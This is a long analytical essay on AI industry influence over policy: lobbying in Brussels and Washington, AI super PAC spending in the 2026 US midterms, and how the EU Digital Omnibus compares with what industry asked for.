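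Other groups meet officials less often. LobbyControl cites an analysis by the news service Table.Media of whom the commissioners' personal staff met in 2025. Companies had 40% of the meetings and business associations 29%, while non-governmental organisations had 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. These figures cover all industries, and a meeting is only an opportunity to persuade. Still, an official who hears from business four times as often as from campaigners will probably know business's objections much better. According to Digital Watch, companies defend their lobbying by saying that it helps lawmakers understand complicated markets and see how a rule would affect innovation. It does help lawmakers in this way, but that help is also part of the difficulty.

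Trade associations let companies lobby under a shared name, which makes it harder to tell whose view is being presented. Corporate Europe Observatory has described DigitalEurope, one of the largest associations, as a voice of the technology giants. DigitalEurope (2026) replied that this was incorrect because the giants are only some of its members. Both sides can be right, because a few members with large budgets and their own policy staff may do most of the drafting. Settling the question would require records of who wrote each position, which associations don't normally publish.

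Companies can also make support look broader than it is. In September 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter, "EU needs AI", presented as the view of European business. LobbyControl found that Meta employed, financed or had a close partnership with at least a third of the supporters. The letter misled readers by hiding these ties, though up to two-thirds of the supporters may have had none.

Funded research influences policy more slowly than direct lobbying. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power, argues that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft have gone well beyond ordinary meetings in trying to weaken EU laws. LobbyControl points out that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with funding from large technology companies, urged the Trump administration to fight back against EU laws. Universities also depend on the companies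 for grants and for the computing power and data that large experiments need.

A company can influence policy debates by funding research without corrupting anybody. If it funds researchers who already doubt the value of regulation, they can hire more assistants, publish more and attend more conferences, so officials will come across their work more often. Each paper may still be honest, so a company's name in the acknowledgements is weak evidence that a paper is wrong. To tell whether funding influenced the findings, one would have to compare funded and unfunded researchers on the same question, and preferably know what they thought before they were funded.

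### Information officials can't get elsewhere

As Dickinson observes, policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and in technology those people mostly work for the companies. Economists increasingly think of lobbying this way. In older models, companies traded political support for protection. *Delegation and Lobbying*, a 2025 paper on the theory, describes how later research treated lobbying as an exchange of information and resources with policymakers who are short of time and expertise.

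An official can rely on a biased source without being captured by it. A simple model, adapted from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), shows why. Suppose a new AI product carries a risk somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the risk. The official wants the strictness of the rule to equal the risk, while the company wants it to be lower by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants. The official knows b but can't check anything the company says.

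If b is 0.1, the company can credibly send only two messages, "low" and "high". It says "low" whenever the risk is below 0.7. The official then assumes that the risk is between 0 and 0.7 and sets the rule in the middle, at 0.35. After "high", the official sets it at 0.85. The cutoff is 0.7 because a company with exactly that risk would like a rule of 0.6, which is halfway between 0.35 and 0.85, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Once b reaches 0.25, no message is credible, and the official ignores the company and always chooses 0.5.

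The average rule in this example is 0.5 whether or not the company speaks, so the company hasn't made regulation laxer overall. But the rule often fits the actual risk badly, which hurts everyone. The company gains a systematic advantage only if the official underestimates b. An official who believes every report will set rules that are 0.1 too lax every time. Cultural capture matters partly because it makes officials likely to think that the industry's interests and the public's are nearly the same.

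AI makes the official's position harder because so much of the relevant information is inside the companies, including what data they used, what their internal tests found and what their unreleased models can do. Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, adds that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay so much more. Von Knebel finds a drawback in each of the usual remedies. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, teach officials a lot but may favour the companies that take part. Staff on loan from companies bring expertise to the regulator but expect to go back to the industry. Advisory councils bring in different views, but somebody has to choose the members.

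### Does the money change outcomes?

Most general research finds a surprisingly weak link between money and political results. In a 2003 article, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much the government has to give away. They reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. The same puzzle applies to Meta, which spends about $24 million a year on lobbying Washington and had revenue of more than $160 billion in 2024. If lobbying reliably produced favorable laws, Meta would be expected to spend far more on it.

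That review covered only donations, but a lobbyist may achieve things that a donation can't. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues 2008, published as a book in 2009) is the largest study of lobbying. The researchers took a random sample of 98 issues on which people lobbied in Washington between 1999 and 2002 and followed each for four years. According to the university magazine UNC Endeavors, they drew on more than 300 interviews, 20,000 lobbying reports and data on 2,221 major participants. They found no correlation between how much a side spent and whether it won, a result that Baumgartner told the magazine left them "all shocked."

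Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power?*, used the same issues and found that businesses and other occupational groups had a clear advantage in resources. But rich organisations often had rich opponents or poor allies, and on most issues nothing changed in four years, whatever anybody spent. Existing policy also reflects earlier battles, so groups that were already powerful may only need to defend what they have.

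The US Congress has at least 99 AI bills before it, by a count that POGO quotes, and a company that wants little regulation mostly needs them to fail. Most bills fail anyway, so their failure is weak evidence of the company's influence. The EU already has an AI Act, so a company that wants less regulation there has to get the law changed, which is much harder. In its Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed loosening the rules in the direction that companies asked for. If the EU does so, that will be better evidence of influence than the failure of a bill in Congress.

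Baumgartner's team compared organised sides with each other, while another well-known study, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared organised groups with the public. Gilens and Page took roughly 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls and recorded where the leading interest groups and industries stood on each. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), the positions of these groups predicted policy much better than public opinion did. This result seems to contradict the findings of Baumgartner's team, but it's quite possible that money rarely decides which lobby wins and that the general public still does badly when it has no lobby.

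There is less research on AI policy specifically, and it is more recent. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. The experts mainly worried about weak regulation or none. They most often said that industry exerts influence through agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy, which came up in 13. Ten interviews mentioned the capture of academics and nine the management of information, while capture of the media and cultural capture through status came up in seven each.

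These are counts of opinions, so the 15 for agenda-setting doesn't show that it is the most effective method. The counts also predate the growth in AI lobbying of the last two years. But they point to a kind of influence that Baumgartner's team would have had trouble seeing, because the team followed issues on which people were already lobbying. Such a sample leaves out any idea that a company has kept off the agenda altogether.

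*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines what companies tell regulators. When an American agency plans a rule, it normally has to invite written comments from the public and consider them. The study covers 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies, which drew 13,698 comments. After removing very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, the researchers used language models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

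Business comments contained less technical evidence than other commenters' did, which counts against the idea that companies are overwhelming officials with it. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. At the same length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses also did not cite their own work unusually often. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

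Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That seems right, but the study provides only limited evidence about dependence on company expertise. Officials could usually have found the cited sources without the company, while information that only the company has, such as an unpublished test result, often comes with no citation. A company that can get a meeting with an official also has less reason to write a careful comment. The researchers also had no data on which comments changed a rule, partly because many of the proposals haven't led to a regulation yet.

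Studies of outcomes outside AI have had mixed results. Tran and colleagues report that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence on American rules, while later ones with more data found it. One of the newest, by Alexander Love, covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they did this to build a record they could defend in court. So an agency that cites a company's comment hasn't necessarily done what the company asked.

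### When AI companies want different things

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO also reports that some companies favour more oversight. For example, Anthropic has publicly argued for strict limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has fought such limits. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 included export controls, according to Axios. POGO's $7.5 million therefore includes money from both sides of this dispute.

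On questions like this one, total spending is a nearly meaningless measure of the industry's power. The officials are also better off than in the model above, because they can hear from two well-informed companies with opposite interests and ask each about the other's claims, which helps even if neither company is neutral.

Disagreement between companies doesn't protect the public on every issue, though. OpenAI and Anthropic are fierce competitors, but Stan reports that both lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defence contracts in the second quarter. Both would benefit from being allowed to train models on copyrighted works, so opposition to that has to come from publishers and artists. On other issues, such as how much companies must reveal about their internal tests, there may be no rich industry on the other side. Strict rules can also keep out newcomers, so a company's support for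 them isn't proof of public spirit.

Lobbying spending is weakest as evidence of capture where companies oppose each other or another organised industry. It is stronger evidence where companies agree, the subject is technical and the public isn't paying attention. Even then, a claim of capture needs evidence that the lobbying changed the result, which spending totals and meeting counts can't provide.

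### Experts who work for parliament

Schaake wants to reduce lawmakers' need for company expertise by giving parliaments an independent technology service, much like the legal services that already advise them. If a company told a member that a safety rule was technically impossible, the member could check the claim with advisers who have no commercial stake in it.

The United States had an office like this for more than twenty years. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The office wrote around 750 reports. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Another report gave the kind of advice the Dutch tax authority seems to have needed. It criticised the Social Security Administration's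 plans for replacing its computers, and the office's supporters credited it with saving hundreds of millions of dollars.

It's hard to say how much of this the office caused. Congress might have restricted lie detectors anyway, because trade unions and civil liberties groups also wanted it to. The claim that a report changed a law needs as much proof as the claim that lobbying did. Some also complained that the office was slow, since full studies often took a year or more and lawmakers sometimes had to vote before they were finished. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut spending ended the office's funding, and it closed. It had cost a little over $20 million a year, less than Meta now spends on lobbying the federal government.

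The closure shows that such a service is easy to lose. Congress has since rebuilt part of the capacity. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team that also assesses new technologies, including AI.

Several European parliaments have kept their services. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has existed since 1989 and is known for short briefings that members can read before a debate. The German Bundestag has had an office for technology assessment since 1990. The European Parliament has had a panel for the same purpose since 1987, including during Schaake's ten years as a member. The panel consists of members of the parliament and commissions many of its studies from outside researchers. Lobbying in Brussels still grew enormously. This suggests that creating an office isn't enough, though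 it doesn't refute her proposal, since the panel is small and doesn't offer every member an adviser on call. An office would need enough staff to answer questions while a law is being negotiated, and salaries high enough to keep them from leaving for technology companies.

Even a well-staffed service would solve only part of the problem. Its experts could tell lawmakers whether a company's argument makes sense and which published research contradicts it, but they wouldn't know what the company found when it tested an unreleased model unless it agreed to share the results or a law forced it to. Parliaments that want to check such claims would have to give their experts a right to see the evidence, and companies would presumably lobby over that right too.

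## Money in elections

Election money can help decide who holds office, while lobbyists have to work with whoever does. In the United States, technology companies and their owners increasingly spend election money through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Super PACs pay for their own advertisements, leaflets and text messages for or against a candidate.

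### How the spending buys influence

The most obvious aim is to help an ally win. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, a committee called American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". AI investors paid for it, but according to the Texas Tribune (2026), the ad didn't explicitly mention AI. It only said that Gober supported investing in technology to "defeat China". This is sensible advertising, because voters mostly care about other things. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues. But voters who see such an ad can elect the committee's candidate without learning what the committee wants from him.

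Many of the candidates backed by AI committees would win anyway. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), the reporter Matt Sledge suggested that committees backing candidates in safe seats may just want a few allies in Congress, since a few members can sometimes stop a law. This spending doesn't change who sits in Congress, so it is closer to lobbying, and it may make members more willing to take a company's calls.

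A super PAC can also try to defeat an opponent, and the attack may frighten lawmakers it did not target. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks crypto and AI money, said that one junior member of Congress will hardly affect AI law. She said the super PACs are largely sending a message to other candidates.

Money probably changes more votes in primaries than in general elections. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that contacting voters in a general election had no effect on whom they chose, presumably because most people vote for their party anyway. They did find effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. Most of the experiments tested visits, calls and letters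 rather than television, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of super PAC spending.

### Who pays, and for what

Leading the Future, the largest AI network, began in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million. It wants one national set of AI rules that overrides stricter state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker, the network's committees have raised about $81 million. Nearly all of it came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million together. The money came from OpenAI's president and investors rather than from the company, although people often describe the network as OpenAI's super PAC.

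The network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, whereas Musk spent his money in 2024 on getting one man elected president. It also has a nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports the network's claim that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The gap of some $60 million may consist of pledges and money given to the nonprofit, but outsiders can't check this.

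The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal rules to replace them. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million to the super PACs, and several employees gave large sums, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Anthropic's gift may be used only to educate the public about AI policy, not for election campaigns, according to a news report reprinted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. That restriction probably matters less than it seems, because a group can spend more of its other donations on elections when a gift funds its educational work.

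By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Although the group campaigns for openness about AI, it doesn't disclose its donors either. One of its leaders, the former congressman Brad Carson, says they include employees of OpenAI and Google, but the public can't see where most of the money came from.

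Meta has concentrated its election money on the states, which have passed most of America's AI laws so far. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that compiles campaign filings, lists one Meta committee for Texas and one for Illinois, which together had spent $1.9 million. Two others held $45 million and $20 million but had not yet spent any of it. Meta also funds a California committee with Google. The website classes all this money as favourable to the industry, and Meta clearly has an interest in electing state lawmakers who will not regulate it closely.

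AI money doesn't all support the same side. In 2026 the two big networks spent millions of dollars against each other. They are perhaps less far apart than their advertisements suggest, since both could accept a national law that replaces state laws, but they disagree on how strict it should be.

### The 2026 midterms

Crypto and AI committees together spent about $250 million on the congressional elections of November 2026 and the primaries before them. Most of it came from the crypto industry, which spent about $170 million (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). AI committees spent the remaining $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

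White published two counts of the results that seem to disagree. The first, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), appeared the morning after the election and covered the 16 general-election races that forecasters rated as toss-ups or as leaning slightly to one side. Of the 12 races that had a result by then, the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine and won two. In the other race, one AI group had backed the Republican in her primary and another had opposed her in the general election.

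Nine days later, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reported that the crypto network Fairshake had won 10 of 18 competitive races. This count covers only Fairshake and includes primaries, so the better result is not directly comparable with White's first count. Fairshake won only one of four competitive general elections, so it presumably won nine of the other 14 races. One of its losses, in Michigan's 4th District, was still too close to call when White made her first count.

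Neither count is strong evidence of the money's effect. All nine losing candidates in the first count were Republicans who lost to Democrats on a night when Democrats won nearly everywhere. A swing that large would probably have beaten most of them whoever paid for their ads, so their losses aren't nine separate tests of whether money works. In Colorado's 8th District, by contrast, AI money from the pro-safety side had gone to the Democrat's campaign and against the Republican, and the Democrat won.

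Ohio is the best example of how much the election year matters. In 2024, crypto committees spent about $40 million to defeat the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, and Fairshake took the credit when he lost. But Donald Trump won Ohio by about 11 points that year. In 2026, Brown ran for the state's other Senate seat, and he won even though the committees spent $64 million. Since the larger sum failed, the national mood probably mattered more than the money in both elections.

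The AI committees put little of their money into these contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compared campaign filings with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two big networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. He finished counting five days before the vote, so late spending may have changed the share somewhat.

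Observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. A September CNN poll, cited by Rouhandeh (2026) in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about AI's growth. A less dramatic explanation is that primaries are a better place to spend money. But Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left, which suggests that it ran out of races where it thought it could help.

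It spent heavily on only one competitive general election, and the candidate it backed lost. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reports.

### The race in New York's 12th District

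The AI industry spent more on one Democratic primary in Manhattan than on any other race. Jerry Nadler was retiring, and his seat was so safely Democratic that the primary would almost certainly decide his successor. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had worked for the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents.

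Leading the Future made him its first target within weeks. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of big technology companies, immediately congratulated him and predicted that the attacks would help his reputation. An early ad from the network warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that the network had spent $1.1 million against him by February, and that Public First's Democratic arm responded with an initial $450,000 in his support.

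Both sides then kept raising their spending. By the primary on 23 June, the two networks had spent $21.3 million, roughly $8 million against Bores and $13 million for him. Rogelberg's total of $27 million also includes other committees that supported Bores, one of them funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. Lasher had once worked for Nadler, and both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported him too, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC with Bloomberg's money spent $10 million on Lasher's campaign.

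Bores's defeat was a success for Leading the Future if it aimed to keep him out of Congress, but not if it aimed to keep his ideas out. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

It's doubtful whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was expected to win, and Lasher had $10 million from Bloomberg behind him. AI money also favored Bores, with $13 million spent for him and $8 million against him, so the spending against him doesn't easily explain his loss. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand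 votes of winning. Calvin is on the opposite side of the debate from Leading the Future, and candidates often rise from single digits as voters learn their names. But the attacks certainly helped make Bores, a little-known assemblyman, famous.

Public First's candidate lost despite $13 million in support. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. The race is weak evidence for the power of AI money on either side. Both networks tried to change the outcome, but the seat went to someone neither had funded, whose AI policy is much the same as Bores's would have been.

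### Counting wins

After the midterms, Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White's own figures give almost the same rate. In her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones:

(74 + 10) / (74 + 18) = 84 / 92 ≈ 91%

But in the races where money could plausibly have changed the result, the rate is

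10 / 18 ≈ 56%

The overall win rate mainly measures how many favourites the committee chose to support. If Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, its overall rate would still have been 74 out of 92, or 80%. It could have raised the rate by giving a small sum to another hundred members in safe seats. White says supporting favourites is a deliberate strategy, and that the small sums also reward members for their loyalty.

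The 56% doesn't measure the money's effect either. Fairshake won ten of the competitive races, and it would have expected to win nine if each had been a coin toss. Measuring whether its spending made any difference would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it. Fairshake also spent most heavily where it lost, which doesn't help its case. About half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side, largely because of Ohio.

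Its supporters can point to gains. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who sits on the Senate Banking Committee, won an unexpectedly difficult race after Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his independent opponent. The opponent had also spoken well of crypto, so the industry might have had a supporter in the seat either way. In Kentucky, Andy Barr won a Senate seat after crypto committees spent nearly $8 million on him in the Republican primary. Crypto generally did better in primaries. Of the $48.5 million it spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million went to the winning side, which fits what Kalla and Broockman found.

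The AI camps disagree about the election results. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, and Anthropic is also part of the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Whether fear works

A super PAC can lose its races and still get the policies it wants if other lawmakers decide that opposing it isn't worth the risk. Bores (2026), a candidate targeted by a super PAC, made this argument in The Nation a week before he lost. He wrote that every other politician would learn from the race whether AI could be kept in check at all.

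Leading the Future has raised enough for about ten attacks as large as the one on Bores. It can't attack everyone who supports a strict AI law, but the threat of an attack can deter lawmakers even if the committee never spends money against them. Suppose a lawmaker thinks that sponsoring an AI bill carries a 10% risk of such an attack, and that the attack would lower the chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. On average, the risk of an attack then lowers the chance of re-election by 1 percentage point. Since few people vote on AI, sponsoring the bill may well raise that chance by less than 1 point, in which case a lawmaker who cares mainly about re-election will drop the bill.

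This calculation depends on how much damage an attack does, not on how favoured candidates do elsewhere, which is why Brown and Bores matter. In 2024, Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that being against crypto was "a good way to end your career". Brown is now back in the Senate. White argues that crypto's power in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear, and that they have much less reason to be afraid after this election. This seems right, though a lawmaker may still want to avoid the months of fundraising needed to survive an attack.

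Public First reduces the threat further by promising to help politicians who are attacked. Bores got more help than he needed to match the attacks. But politicians who count on this help are relying on a network with close ties to one AI company, whose products would be subject to the rules they want to write. Having money on both sides is better for competition between views than having it on only one, but it doesn't make politicians any less dependent on the industry.

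There is little evidence that lawmakers have changed position. The best case for deterrence comes from crypto. About six months after Brown's defeat in 2024, 18 Democratic senators voted for a federal law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of the dollar. Some may have voted out of fear, but others had supported such a law for years or thought weak rules were better than none, and we can't tell these motives apart from the vote alone. In September 2026, after Fairshake had already put money into the midterms, the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, the broader bill that mattered most to the industry.

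Most of the visible movement on AI has been towards stricter rules. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia refused to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure, campaigned against AI super PACs, and won a seat in the state Senate. Sledge noticed that general election candidates were competing to be seen as the one who favoured AI safety and regulation. In most of these cases, the simplest explanation is that voters had turned against AI and candidates feared them more than the super PACs.

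Still, a handful of interviews with successful candidates can't rule out that the committees have scared other lawmakers out of introducing AI bills. Lawmakers who defy the committees are easier to find because they campaign on it. To detect whether others were deterred, researchers would have to follow legislators who had sponsored AI bills before August 2025 and see whether those most vulnerable to the committees, such as members facing close primaries, later sponsored fewer than the rest.

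## Who shaped the AI rules in Brussels and Washington

The text of a law can be better evidence of influence than a spending total or an election result, because anyone can compare what companies asked for with what a government proposed and what lawmakers passed. Companies wanted the EU to loosen its existing laws and the US Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission presented its Digital Omnibus, a package of two bills to amend several laws at once. One bill covers the AI Act, and the other covers the data laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the rules on cookies. The Commission expected the package to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

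The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. Most of these rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them. It also proposed that providers who decide their own system in a sensitive field isn't high-risk should no longer have to register it in an EU database. The third big change would let developers of all kinds of AI use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias.

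Under the proposed data rules, information would no longer count as personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person behind it, even if somebody else can. Companies could train AI on personal data without consent, although people could still object. Companies could also refuse some of people's requests to see their own data, fully automate more decisions, and set some cookies without consent.

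Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (January 2026) set these eight changes beside passages from industry papers. The Good Lobby (2026), a group that campaigns for more equal access to policymakers, counted seven close matches. The exception is the change on automated decisions, which the analysis itself attributes mainly to insurers.

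One of the closest matches between industry requests and the Commission's proposals concerns registration. DigitalEurope asked the EU to "abolish the mandatory registration of AI systems" and the databases along with it. Dot Europe, another association with technology giants among its members, asked only to exempt providers who had given concrete reasons why their system posed no significant risk. The Commission's proposal to delete Article 49(2), which requires these providers to register, would have given Dot Europe exactly what it wanted and met part of DigitalEurope's request.

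The Commission's proposal on access to personal data matches what Google asked for much less closely. In August 2025, Google asked the German government to support a right to refuse requests that would take "a disproportionate effort" to answer. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse when a person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company with complicated systems might use Google's version against almost anyone, because it depends on how much effort an answer takes. The Commission's version depends on the person's motive, so a company might use it to refuse a dismissed driver who wants evidence for a lawsuit.

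Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl point out that the German government lobbied the Commission for this change, so Google may have influenced it indirectly. But the idea changed a great deal on the way, and European employers have their own reasons to dislike such requests. If this match is left out, the score is six out of eight.

### How much a match proves

The two groups chose the eight changes while campaigning against the package. They had good reason to pick the changes that mattered most for people's rights, but technology companies had also lobbied hardest on those changes. A fair score would cover every change in the package and every demand companies made.

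The analysis doesn't count the demands that the Commission refused, but its quotations include some. Meta wanted the EU to pause the AI Act before reforming it. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the whole register, and Google would have preferred to delete the cookie rule.

Even a perfect match can be weak evidence if the Commission would have proposed much the same thing anyway. Suppose that a Commission under the companies' influence would match their position on any given change 90% of the time, while one that simply wanted to cut red tape would match it 70% of the time. Seven matches in eight are then only about twice as likely if the companies were influential:

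(0.9⁷ × 0.1) / (0.7⁷ × 0.3) ≈ 1.9

If the independent Commission would match the companies only 30% of the time, the same score is about 300 times as likely under influence. So the result depends almost entirely on the second percentage, which nobody has measured. (The calculation also treats the eight changes as a random sample, which is generous to the analysis.)

There is reason to think this percentage is fairly high. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness had made simpler regulation a priority for the Commission. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* traces the omnibus to that report, two others, and member states' calls for simpler rules. Berjon thinks most of the provisions would work against the Commission's own aims, which suggests that officials can write a bad simplification law without anyone dictating it to them.

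European companies wanted a delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral AI, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. This weakens the claim that American giants caused the delay, but not the claim that industry did.

The change to the definition of personal data may also have come from a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that coded data isn't always personal for a recipient who can't decode it. The Commission could say it was writing this ruling into law, though the EU's data protection supervisor thought the Commission's text would significantly narrow what counts as personal data.

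American trade pressure probably explains less than its critics think. The Trump administration supported the campaign to delay the AI Act, but the European laws it attacked most loudly were the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and the omnibus left both almost untouched.

The Good Lobby makes a different argument, about procedure. It says that if the Commission skips public consultations and impact assessments, whoever has the largest lobbying budget will fill the gap. The point about impact assessments is a good one. The Commission proposed the package without a full one, as Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus*, an article about a study by the European Trade Union Institute. The study found that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights, the kind of effect an assessment should identify. Officials who haven't worked out who gains and who loses are poorly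 placed to question a company's claims. But the Commission did ask the public for views, and several of the industry passages in the January analysis come from the replies.

The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a page that collects companies' answers to such accusations, lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. Several companies and associations, including Apple, TikTok and DigitalEurope, rejected claims that Corporate Europe Observatory made in a second report, about a planned law on addictive design. The lack of a response from the other three is weak evidence either way, since a company gains little from arguing with campaigners about who wrote a sentence.

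### What the EU adopted

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the Commission's proposals, and either can demand changes. They had to act quickly on the AI bill because the high-risk duties would otherwise have started in August 2026. The final law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

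| Industry's demand | The Commission's proposal | The law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk duties until at least 12 months after the standards are ready | Start them 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards and tools are ready, with a latest date for each group | Fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products |
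| Stop registering systems that their providers consider not high-risk | Delete the duty | Duty kept, with less information to submit |
| Allow sensitive data for correcting bias in all AI systems | Allow it where necessary | Allowed only where strictly necessary, with safeguards |

The delay benefited the companies by giving stand-alone systems 16 more months without these duties, but it is hard to establish that lobbying caused it. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as a reason for the changes, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains the delay the same way. Without standards, companies would have had to obey the law before they had detailed guidance on how to do so. Some delay was therefore likely even without lobbying, though lobbying may have made it longer. Companies' own employees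 also sit on the committees that write the standards, so the lateness wasn't entirely outside the industry's control, although nobody has shown that these employees caused it.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Parliament and the Council both rejected the Commission's flexible start date. If the EU had accepted the industry's version, which had no final date, each delay in the standards could have delayed the duties again.

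The companies persuaded the Commission on registration, or at least agreed with it, but their position did not prevail. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 49* still requires a provider who decides that a system isn't high-risk to register it. The form is shorter, but national authorities can ask to see the provider's reasons.

The law also contains provisions that no technology company had asked for. It bans AI systems that are meant to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, or that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The Commission hadn't proposed this ban. It had also wanted to drop companies' duty to promote AI literacy among their staff, but the Parliament insisted on keeping a softer version. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, becomes the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose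 model, with powers to inspect and fine. Large companies may well prefer one supervisor to 27, but a captured legislature would be unlikely to grant it these powers.

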